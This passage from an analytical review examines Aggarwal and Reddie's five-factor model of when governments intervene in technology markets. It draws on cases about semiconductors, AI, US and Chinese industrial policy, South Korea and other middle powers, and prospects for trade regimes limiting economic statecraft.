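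The comparison doesn't isolate fixed costs, because chips also differ from apps on most of the other factors. Few firms make the most advanced chips, many countries depend on foreign suppliers, armed forces need them, and the United States and China are competing over them. All of these differences make intervention more likely, so the example doesn't show how much the cost of the plant contributes.

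Apps can also attract strategic intervention. In 2024 the US Congress passed a law that required the Chinese owner of TikTok, a video app, to sell its American business or lose access to American app stores. The market proposition alone would predict little such action, since video apps are easy to write. A defender of the model could reply that a social network is hard to replace once millions of people use it. That seems correct, but it makes the model's prediction depend on whether a researcher looks at the software or the network.

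AI raises a similar problem. Aggarwal and Reddie think the high initial cost of staff and computing power, together with the chance to use one system for many purposes, has encouraged governments to support the industry. ITIF's *Tip of the Iceberg* (2025), a study by a Washington think tank, put the computing cost of training a competitive large language model at more than $100 million. Aggarwal and Reddie add in a footnote that it is unclear whether entry costs will stay high. They may stay high for developers of the leading models but be low for companies that build products on those models.

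On domestic politics, Aggarwal and Reddie say little about AI specifically, making only general remarks about large technology companies and surveillance. They say more about its technological characteristics. AI is dual-use, because similar algorithms can serve civilian automation and autonomous weapons. It is also a general-purpose technology, so a country that falls behind could suffer in defence, finance and healthcare at once. No binding global treaty governs AI, so states can largely act alone. American officials increasingly treat leadership in AI as a contest in which China's gain is America's loss, and have responded with bans on chip exports and visa restrictions on scientists.

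Most of these points suggest heavy intervention, but the spillovers may not. Aggarwal and Reddie write that productivity gains might persuade governments to allow wide experimentation and diffusion "at least until negative externalities loom larger". These points conflict less than they seem to, because a government can let its own companies experiment freely while denying chips to a rival. The model would be clearer if it treated openness at home and openness abroad separately.

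### How much the model explains

Aggarwal and Reddie offer their model as a way to explain "when and how governments intervene in their markets" and say that the features of a technology will often predict how strongly states act. They also hope the model will "help guide further empirical work", a more modest claim that is much easier to defend.

The main difficulty is that the factors have no weights or thresholds. Aggarwal and Reddie mention the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, but not the score at which a government should start to worry. This matters most when the factors conflict. Encryption software is dual-use, which favours export controls, but it is fairly cheap to write and many firms can supply it, which favours not intervening. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition until 1996 and relaxed its controls over the next few years. Aggarwal and Reddie attribute the American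 attitude of that period to confidence after the Cold War. Lobbying by software companies and the availability of foreign products could also explain the change, and both fit other parts of the model. The model is hard to refute if it can draw on whichever factor suits the result.

Some of the factors also overlap. High fixed costs are a technological characteristic, but they are also one of the main barriers to entry, which are a market condition. Dependence on foreign suppliers appears under both headings too, so a researcher who counted the reasons to intervene would count some of them twice. International regimes cause another problem, because a government that writes a new standard is using a beyond-the-border measure and changing one of the five factors at the same time. The researcher then has to check whether the change in the regime or the intervention came first.

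In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe take a narrower approach, asking when officials *should* treat a resource or technology as strategic. They answer that it must involve important externalities that bear on rivalry between states and that firms or armed forces won't handle well on their own. They distinguish three forms, which they call cumulative, infrastructure and dependency logics. This gives a single test, which the five-factor model lacks, but it tests whether intervention is good policy. Governments often intervene for worse reasons, and the five-factor model, which includes lobbying and captured bureaucracies, is better suited to explaining what they do.

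The five factors are probably most useful as a checklist before attributing an intervention to a single cause. Researchers could develop them into a theory by comparing cases that differ on only one factor, such as two countries that depend equally on foreign chips but have different relations between government and business.

### Who has used the work

Other scholars have cited Aggarwal and Reddie's framework more often than they have tested it. In *US economic statecraft and great power competition*, Lee and Maher (2022) list the pair's 2021 article on trade among their references but develop their own theory. It explains US strategy by what kind of economic or technological capability American officials thought a rival had and what kind of security challenge they thought it posed. Combining these two variables gives four strategies: economic containment, technological containment, national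 economic competition and national technological competition.

Lee and Maher apply this to the Soviet Union, Japan and China. In the 1980s Washington pressed Japan to limit exports, adjust its currency and sign semiconductor agreements, but never placed it under comprehensive export controls like those on the Soviet bloc. Washington has contained particular Chinese companies without trying to separate the two economies altogether. The cases support Aggarwal and Reddie's earlier point that Japan is a poor guide to China policy. Lee and Maher's theory is more specific than the five-factor model, with fewer causes and a defined set of outcomes, but their cases don't test that model. Their article, too, appeared in Aggarwal's own journal, *Business and Politics*, so it doesn't show interest from outside that journal.

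Tijerina (2022), in *Industrial policy and governments' cybersecurity capacity*, cites the 2018 cybersecurity articles and the 2020 article on new economic statecraft. The study compares countries using ordinary least squares regression, a standard method for estimating how one quantity varies with others. Tijerina found a significant relationship between industrial policy and cybersecurity capacity, and an interaction between that capacity and research and development once the regression controlled for a country's level of development. The result is relevant to whether industrial policy works, while Aggarwal and Reddie's model is about why governments adopt it. It also remains uncertain whether industrial policy improves cybersecurity, because countries with better cybersecurity may simply be better at running industrial policy.

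The closest thing to a test of the model is *Geopoliticized Industrial Policy* (Lin and Zhu 2025), a working paper on American subsidies. Lin and Zhu ask whether federal money goes to firms that matter in the rivalry with China or to firms with political connections. These two explanations correspond roughly to the model's systemic and domestic factors, but Lin and Zhu don't set out to test the model and cite Aggarwal and Reddie only once, in a review of earlier research.

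Lin and Zhu matched a database of subsidies with company records and obtained about 2.48 million observations of large American firms between 2010 and 2021, each covering one firm in one year. Only 0.35 percent of the observations involved a federal subsidy. They used a form of logistic regression suited to rare events and allowed for differences between industries, states and years. These were the main results:

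- Working in an industry that overlapped with "Made in China 2025", Beijing's plan for advanced manufacturing, raised the probability of a subsidy by 0.17 percentage points.
- Greater local exposure to Chinese imports raised it by 0.025 points for each standard deviation.
- Firms that had lobbied on bills sponsored by Democrats gained 0.21 points, and those that had lobbied on Republican bills gained 0.28.
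- Belonging to the military-industrial complex made no statistically significant difference, and neither, in the main model, did a location in a swing district or in one that strongly supported the president.

Both rivalry and political connections seem to matter, and connections have at least as large an effect as the Chinese plan. This supports Aggarwal and Reddie's view that a single cause isn't enough. The military result fits their model less well, because the model emphasises dual use. Lin and Zhu suggest that defence firms may receive their support through procurement contracts, which the subsidy data exclude, or that the rivalry with China is mainly economic and technological.

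The other results also call for caution. Firms that want subsidies have a reason to lobby, so lobbying may partly reflect demand for money rather than favouritism. Lin and Zhu also appear to apply the "Made in China 2025" label to the whole period, although Beijing announced the plan only in 2015. Some of the measured effect could therefore come from an older American preference for high-technology industries, even though they control for industries in which the United States already had an advantage. The data end before the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and cover only one country, so they can't be used to test whether strong states intervene differently from weak ones.

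## What they say about the United States, China, middle powers and trade rules

When Aggarwal and Reddie write about particular countries, they compare strong and weak states, using judgement and selected cases rather than a dataset like Lin and Zhu's. In their 2023 commentary, they call the United States "arguably uniquely ill suited" to economic statecraft and contrast it with strong states such as China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

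### The United States

American firms often lobby for protection, and many agencies share the power to make policy. In Aggarwal and Reddie's view, neither the Commerce Department nor the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy compares with Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which has long coordinated Japanese industrial policy. American technology companies also need China as a supplier and a customer, so they are reluctant to support their government's restrictions.

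The main historical example is Sematech, the 1987 chip consortium through which Washington wanted to help American chipmakers catch up with Japan. The year before, Washington had signed an agreement with Tokyo to stop the dumping of cheap chips in the United States and raise the American share of the Japanese market. The American industry recovered in the early 1990s, but people still dispute how much these policies contributed. Critics said that competitors struggled to run a joint project, that a $1 million entry fee kept out smaller firms and that Sematech produced little serious innovation. Some also said that private investment fell in response to Sematech's spending. By Aggarwal and Reddie's account, Japanese firms had joined by 1996, which they consider the most telling point. If so, the consortium had lost its national purpose, but it had not necessarily failed, because American chipmakers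 had recovered by then.

Aggarwal and Reddie write that the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $280 billion to reduce American reliance on overseas supply chains. That figure is the total for the whole law, including roughly $200 billion that Congress authorised mainly for scientific research but still had to fund through later budgets. Congress provided about $53 billion for semiconductor programmes, and a tax credit for chip plants added an estimated $24 billion, so the chip provisions make up less than a third of the $280 billion.

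The law also bars companies that accept a subsidy from significantly expanding their production of advanced chips in China for ten years. Aggarwal and Reddie point to this use of a domestic subsidy to limit investment abroad as an explicit link between industrial policy and investment regulation.

They warn that bringing production home is expensive and that governments find it hard to stop paying. Protected firms want as much support as possible and never want it to end. Sematech is poor evidence for either point, because it was a research consortium that didn't move factories back to the United States, and its board voted in 1994 to give up federal funding after 1996. Aggarwal gave better evidence about costs in an interview with Kim (2026), *Dr. Aggarwal on the Rise of New Economic Statecraft*. He said that Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which are investing in Texas and Arizona,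 report that they can't find workers with the necessary skills.

Aggarwal and Reddie also warn that rivals will retaliate and that allies may have interests of their own. Both happened in 2023. After years of American restrictions on Huawei and other Chinese firms, Beijing banned memory chips made by the American company Micron from systems that handle critical information. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK hynix, could supply replacements, which Aggarwal and Reddie argue made Beijing's decision easier. Washington asked the Korean firms not to fill the gap, although they stood to gain a significant share of the Chinese market.

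In Hirschman's terms, Micron was more dependent on China than the reverse. The case also suggests that retaliation has limits, because Beijing has much less reason to ban a product that nobody else can supply.

### Which industries are strategic?

These costs are easier to justify if the protected industry really matters for security. Firms therefore have a reason to say that theirs does, as American wool producers did in the 1950s. Aggarwal told Kim that he teaches business students to seek protection by screaming "national security" or "jobs", and to scream both if neither works.

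He and his collaborators have been studying whether governments can define in advance which industries are vital. He fears that without such a definition, governments will protect declining "sunset industries" at the expense of new ones. He thinks clear criteria are especially hard to develop in a democracy, where politicians worry about seeming weak on security, but he described false claims as a problem in many countries. He didn't propose any criteria in the interview.

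Criteria would help because firms would have to meet a standard that officials had written before the firms asked for money. The criteria would also have to cover products that become important to security unexpectedly. Aggarwal and Reddie note that protective medical equipment became a security concern during the coronavirus pandemic, and a list of strategic industries from 2019 would probably have left it out. A test based on supply would work better than a list. Officials could ask how many countries make a product and how quickly a new producer could start. The market conditions in the five-factor model cover these questions but set no thresholds.

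### China

Aggarwal and Reddie present China as much more capable. In the Issues & Studies article, they describe civil–military integration as a cornerstone of its industrial policy. Civilian companies and the armed forces share technology, so support for an electronics firm can serve both commercial and military purposes. Following Barry Naughton and Kellee Tsai, they call the wider system "state capitalism". Large parts of the economy run on markets, but the state controls strategic sectors and finance, and the Communist Party controls personnel.

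China has used access to its market to obtain foreign technology. It opened to foreign investors in the late 1970s under strict oversight. In the 1990s it introduced a catalogue that classed investments as encouraged, restricted or prohibited, with conditions on the technology firms could bring in. A law in force since January 2020 forbids officials from forcing technology transfers "through administrative measures". That wording wouldn't necessarily stop a Chinese company from asking for technology as a condition of a joint venture.

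Chinese investors also bought stakes in foreign technology firms. Baidu and JD, for example, invested in ZestFinance, a Californian AI company. The US Defense Department's innovation unit reported other ways of acquiring technology, including reverse engineering, recruiting specialists and academic partnerships. Chinese direct investment in the United States then fell from $46 billion in 2016 to $4.8 billion in 2018. Aggarwal and Reddie link the fall to tighter American policies. Those policies can explain only part of it, because China began restricting outward investment in late 2016 and Congress didn't pass its new investment-screening law until August 2018.

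China's longer-term aim is self-reliance. Under "Made in China 2025", officials direct investment into fields such as aerospace and computing through government-guided funds, and the leadership wants state-owned firms to become national champions. Aggarwal and Reddie count 120 Chinese companies in the Fortune Global 500 in 2018, up from 18 in 2005. But Fortune ranks companies by revenue, and the list includes banks and oil companies, so the increase is weak evidence of technological strength.

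*How China Outsmarts WTO Rulings in the Wind Industry* (2015), by the political scientist Seung-Youn Oh, helps explain how China could do so much of this as a WTO member. Oh found that Beijing freely introduced industrial policies for wind turbines and removed them when other countries brought disputes. She calls this "convenient compliance" and attributes it to calculation, not to an acceptance of international norms. The method works because a measure may help a country's firms for years before the country loses a WTO case, and the country then normally has to withdraw the measure but doesn't have to compensate anyone for past losses.

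Oh (2021), in *China's Race to the Top*, describes the same practice in the car industry. For example, in 2005 China began charging manufacturers a higher duty on imported parts if their cars contained too many of them. The WTO ruled against the charge in 2008, but China kept it until 2009, which gave manufacturers a strong reason to buy Chinese parts for four years. Oh also connects China's domestic and foreign policy. The Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, opens foreign markets to Chinese companies, while diplomatic disputes give Beijing political grounds to discriminate against foreign competitors in China.

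Oh finds that local policies in China support local champions and create excess capacity, so all this shouldn't be treated as the work of a single planner. In the same 2021 journal issue, Simon Evenett found that American cities and states also subsidise car plants, mostly through tax breaks, and that many don't report them as they should. It is unclear how far local governments in either country follow the national government's lead. For subsidies, at least, the contrast between a strong China and a weak United States is less sharp than Aggarwal and Reddie's labels suggest.

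### Middle powers

Aggarwal and Reddie describe middle powers as states that can influence the great powers while resisting one of them, siding with one or hedging between the two. Their 2020 cases were Japan and South Korea, which both tightened control over technology. American investors worried that Japan's new rules would reduce foreign investment, while South Korean industry associations, including the chipmakers' association, helped bring about the tighter controls in their country. China had also imposed sanctions on South Korea's tourism industry after the country agreed to host an American missile defence system.

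In the 2025 special issue on middle powers, *Middle spacepowers integration with the global supply chain for the space industry* (Lin, Matthews and Olsen 2025) compares Taiwan and Thailand. Taiwan follows the state-led model it used for semiconductors. Its government promotes domestic satellite development and encourages companies to supply cheaper components to American firms such as SpaceX. Thailand relies on partnerships with Europe, the United States and China. Taiwan's approach has brought more public investment and closer ties with the United States, but Taiwan has limited ability to expand its satellite capabilities globally. In both countries, success will depend partly on American regulations and on the space race between the United States and China. The comparison is useful for the five-factor model because the industry is the same while the political systems differ. However, Taiwan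 is also more diplomatically isolated than Thailand, which could explain why it has fewer partners to choose from.

South Korea's response to Japanese export restrictions shows that a capable government can still make poor industrial policy. In 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered compensation for wartime forced labour. In July 2019 Japan restricted exports of three materials that Korean chipmakers needed, citing its essential security interests. President Moon Jae-in's government responded with a programme to make more materials, parts and equipment at home. Koo's *Securitizing high-technology industries* found that the programme met very few of the criteria for good industrial policy. Aggarwal and Reddie's summary of the study describes the ministry in charge as competent but politically captured. It says the programme lacked clear milestones and ways to correct mistakes, and kept alive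 "zombie" firms that depended on support.

South Korea's dependence on Japan did fall. At the time of the restrictions, Japan supplied 92 percent of South Korea's imported photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical used to print chips, and 44 percent of its imported hydrogen fluoride. Asia Business Daily reported a steady decline after companies developed domestic products and found other suppliers. Koo could still be right, because a programme can reach its goal and still waste money, and companies had good reason to look for new suppliers even without a subsidy.

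In January 2026, China banned exports to Japan of dual-use goods that could strengthen the Japanese military, and South Korea began trying to reduce its reliance on the Japanese materials affected. The Korea Times (2026) observed that this effectively helped Beijing achieve one of its aims. South Korea was exposed indirectly, because Japan depended on China, and a government that looked only at direct imports would have missed the risk.

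South Korea's position between Washington and Beijing is even harder. According to Aggarwal and Reddie, Chung-in Moon and Wonho Yeon call it a "sandwich dilemma". The United States has the better technology, but China is South Korea's largest trading partner and the main market for its chipmakers. South Korea has joined the Chip 4 alliance, an American-led semiconductor group, and cooperates on export controls. Some Korean companies invest in the United States, while others, especially in chips and cars, have expanded in China.

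Seungjoo Lee sees a clearer change of strategy in South Korea. For years Seoul avoided committing itself to the United States or China, which worked until each demanded more cooperation at the other's expense. Seoul then began to diversify its supply chains and subsidise production at home. Foreign pressure made this easier, because politicians who might have opposed tax breaks for chipmakers could see other governments offering them. Even so, bargaining among the government, legislators and companies left the tax credits smaller than planned.

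The two accounts are compatible, since a government can adopt a strategy that its companies only partly follow. *The Limits of Great Power Economic Statecraft* (Friedlander 2026) argues that economic coercion by great powers has passed its peak and that middle powers will probably benefit. The two accounts give some reason to doubt this. South Korea may gain when one power bans the other's products, as with the Micron ban, but its companies remain exposed to the next restriction.

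### Could new trade rules restrain economic statecraft?

Middle powers would benefit from rules that constrained both the United States and China. In 2021 Aggarwal and Reddie considered whether governments might create such rules, in terms of the demand for them and their supply. They defined a regime more narrowly than in their five-factor model, as rules that limit unilateral controls and regulate bilateral agreements.

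Governments want a regime when separate deals become burdensome to negotiate, or when they prefer to influence others through rules instead of direct coercion. They may also want to stop a special arrangement from undermining a broader institution they value. An international commitment can also help them refuse their own lobbyists. A hegemon has usually supplied these regimes, meaning a state so powerful that it gains from organising cooperation even when doing so is a considerable burden.

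Cotton textiles are the historical precedent. In the 1950s, rising imports from Japan and Hong Kong alarmed manufacturers in richer countries. The United States persuaded Japan to limit its exports, but goods from Hong Kong replaced the Japanese ones. The United States couldn't get a binding promise from Hong Kong, because larger and smaller exporters there had very different interests. Britain got promises from India, Pakistan and Hong Kong, while continental European governments simply imposed quotas.

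In 1959 the United States asked the members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, for a common solution. They agreed on a Short Term Arrangement in 1961 and a Long Term Arrangement in 1962. Importing countries could restrict imports of cotton goods, but had to let them grow by 5 percent a year or negotiate a bilateral agreement that allowed more. The arrangement reduced the number of separate negotiations, helped Washington resist its textile lobby and kept the exception inside GATT. The United States was powerful enough to organise it, and competition with the Soviet Union made Washington more willing to offer concessions to allies and developing countries.

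The cotton arrangement has limits as a precedent. It managed protection without ending it, and its successors lasted until 2005. It also dealt with commercial losses, which governments could limit by agreeing on how fast imports could grow, but a government that fears a rival's weapons is unlikely to guarantee that rival 5 percent more advanced chips every year.

Aggarwal and Reddie did see some demand for a regime on economic statecraft. Washington could use one to stop forced technology transfers, and Beijing could use it to protect foreign markets for Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company. Supply looked much less promising. With two rival superpowers, they thought, the world was more likely to divide into two spheres with separate institutions, although trade between the United States and China might still encourage cooperation. They considered three designs:

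- WTO members could extend the organisation's own rules, as they did in the 1990s for services and intellectual property. Aggarwal and Reddie thought this unlikely after the failure of the Doha Round, the last attempt at a broad global trade deal.
- Governments could negotiate agreements for particular sectors and nest them within the WTO. The Information Technology Agreement is an example.
- Governments could build separate regimes for fields such as digital technology, telecommunications and biotechnology, without WTO oversight.

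Bown (2023), in *Industrial Policy and the WTO*, favours something close to the first design, arguing that members may need to tackle industrial policy and subsidies directly for the WTO to remain relevant. This design would cover the most countries, but WTO members decide by consensus, so the United States and China would both have to agree. Separate regimes would be easier to start, but they leave less room for bargaining, because a country that makes a concession on telecoms can't get one on agriculture in return.

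Aggarwal and Reddie became more pessimistic about international institutions. In 2021 they were "guardedly optimistic" that the WTO could overcome its immediate troubles, including the American refusal to approve judges for its appeals body. In *Searching for global equilibrium* (2024), they argued that new economic statecraft was increasingly threatening the stability of the global economic system and, in the subtitle, that it "undermines international institutions". This complicates their five-factor model, in which weak regimes make intervention more likely. If intervention also weakens regimes, the two could reinforce each other.

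### From Phase One to fragmentation

The Phase One deal between the United States and China, signed in January 2020, was an early test of these ideas. China promised to strengthen its protection of intellectual property and to buy, over two years, at least $200 billion more in American goods and services than 2017 levels. The two governments agreed to handle disputes through regular bilateral consultations. Aggarwal and Reddie expected these purchases to lead China to buy less from other countries, which might prompt American allies to press for an international agreement.

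China didn't make the extra purchases. According to a separate tally by Bown, by the end of 2021 it had bought only about 58 percent of the promised total, less than it imported before the trade war. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall, especially in travel. Because the purchases fell short, the expected pressure from allies was never properly tested, but the deal fits Aggarwal and Reddie's simpler scenario, in which unilateral measures and bilateral bargains continue without a wider regime.

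Later trade policy does too. In April 2025 President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world. Two months later, American and Chinese negotiators in London agreed to ease export controls on both sides, "at least for the moment", in the words of The Diplomat's *Economic Statecraft and Supply Chains in the Asia-Pacific* (2025). China's restrictions on Japan in January 2026 were again unilateral, and so was the American rule on chips for foreign data centres that took effect in November 2026.

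Aggarwal told Kim that the United States had used coercive trade measures before, notably against Japanese cars under President Reagan, but that Trump's had escaped WTO review. That isn't quite right, because WTO panels ruled in 2020 against his first administration's tariffs on Chinese goods and in 2022 against its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The rulings had no binding effect because the United States appealed to a body that no longer had enough judges to hear a case. Aggarwal also blamed President Biden for not rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among Pacific countries that Trump had abandoned. He called giving up the agreement a strategic mistake, since it was partly meant to contain China.

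In April 2026 he forecast that the trading order would fragment without collapsing. He expects overlapping bilateral, regional and sectoral agreements that don't fully fit together, and less attention to the WTO. Supply chains may divide into a North American group and an Asian one built around China and Southeast Asia. He no longer thinks it is clear that smaller agreements will become building blocks for global rules, as economists once hoped.

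Aggarwal's interview contains elements of two different predictions, a patchwork of agreements and two separate spheres. The evidence so far favours the patchwork. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which he presents as part of China's institutional strategy, began as a project of the Southeast Asian countries and includes Japan, South Korea and Australia, all American allies. The successor to the Trans-Pacific Partnership includes neither the United States nor China.

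Even the North American group is uncertain. The United States has put trade pressure on Canada and Mexico, although car production depends on supply chains that run through all three countries. Their trade agreement was due for renewal when Aggarwal spoke, and he said that Washington still hadn't decided how it wanted to treat its two neighbours.
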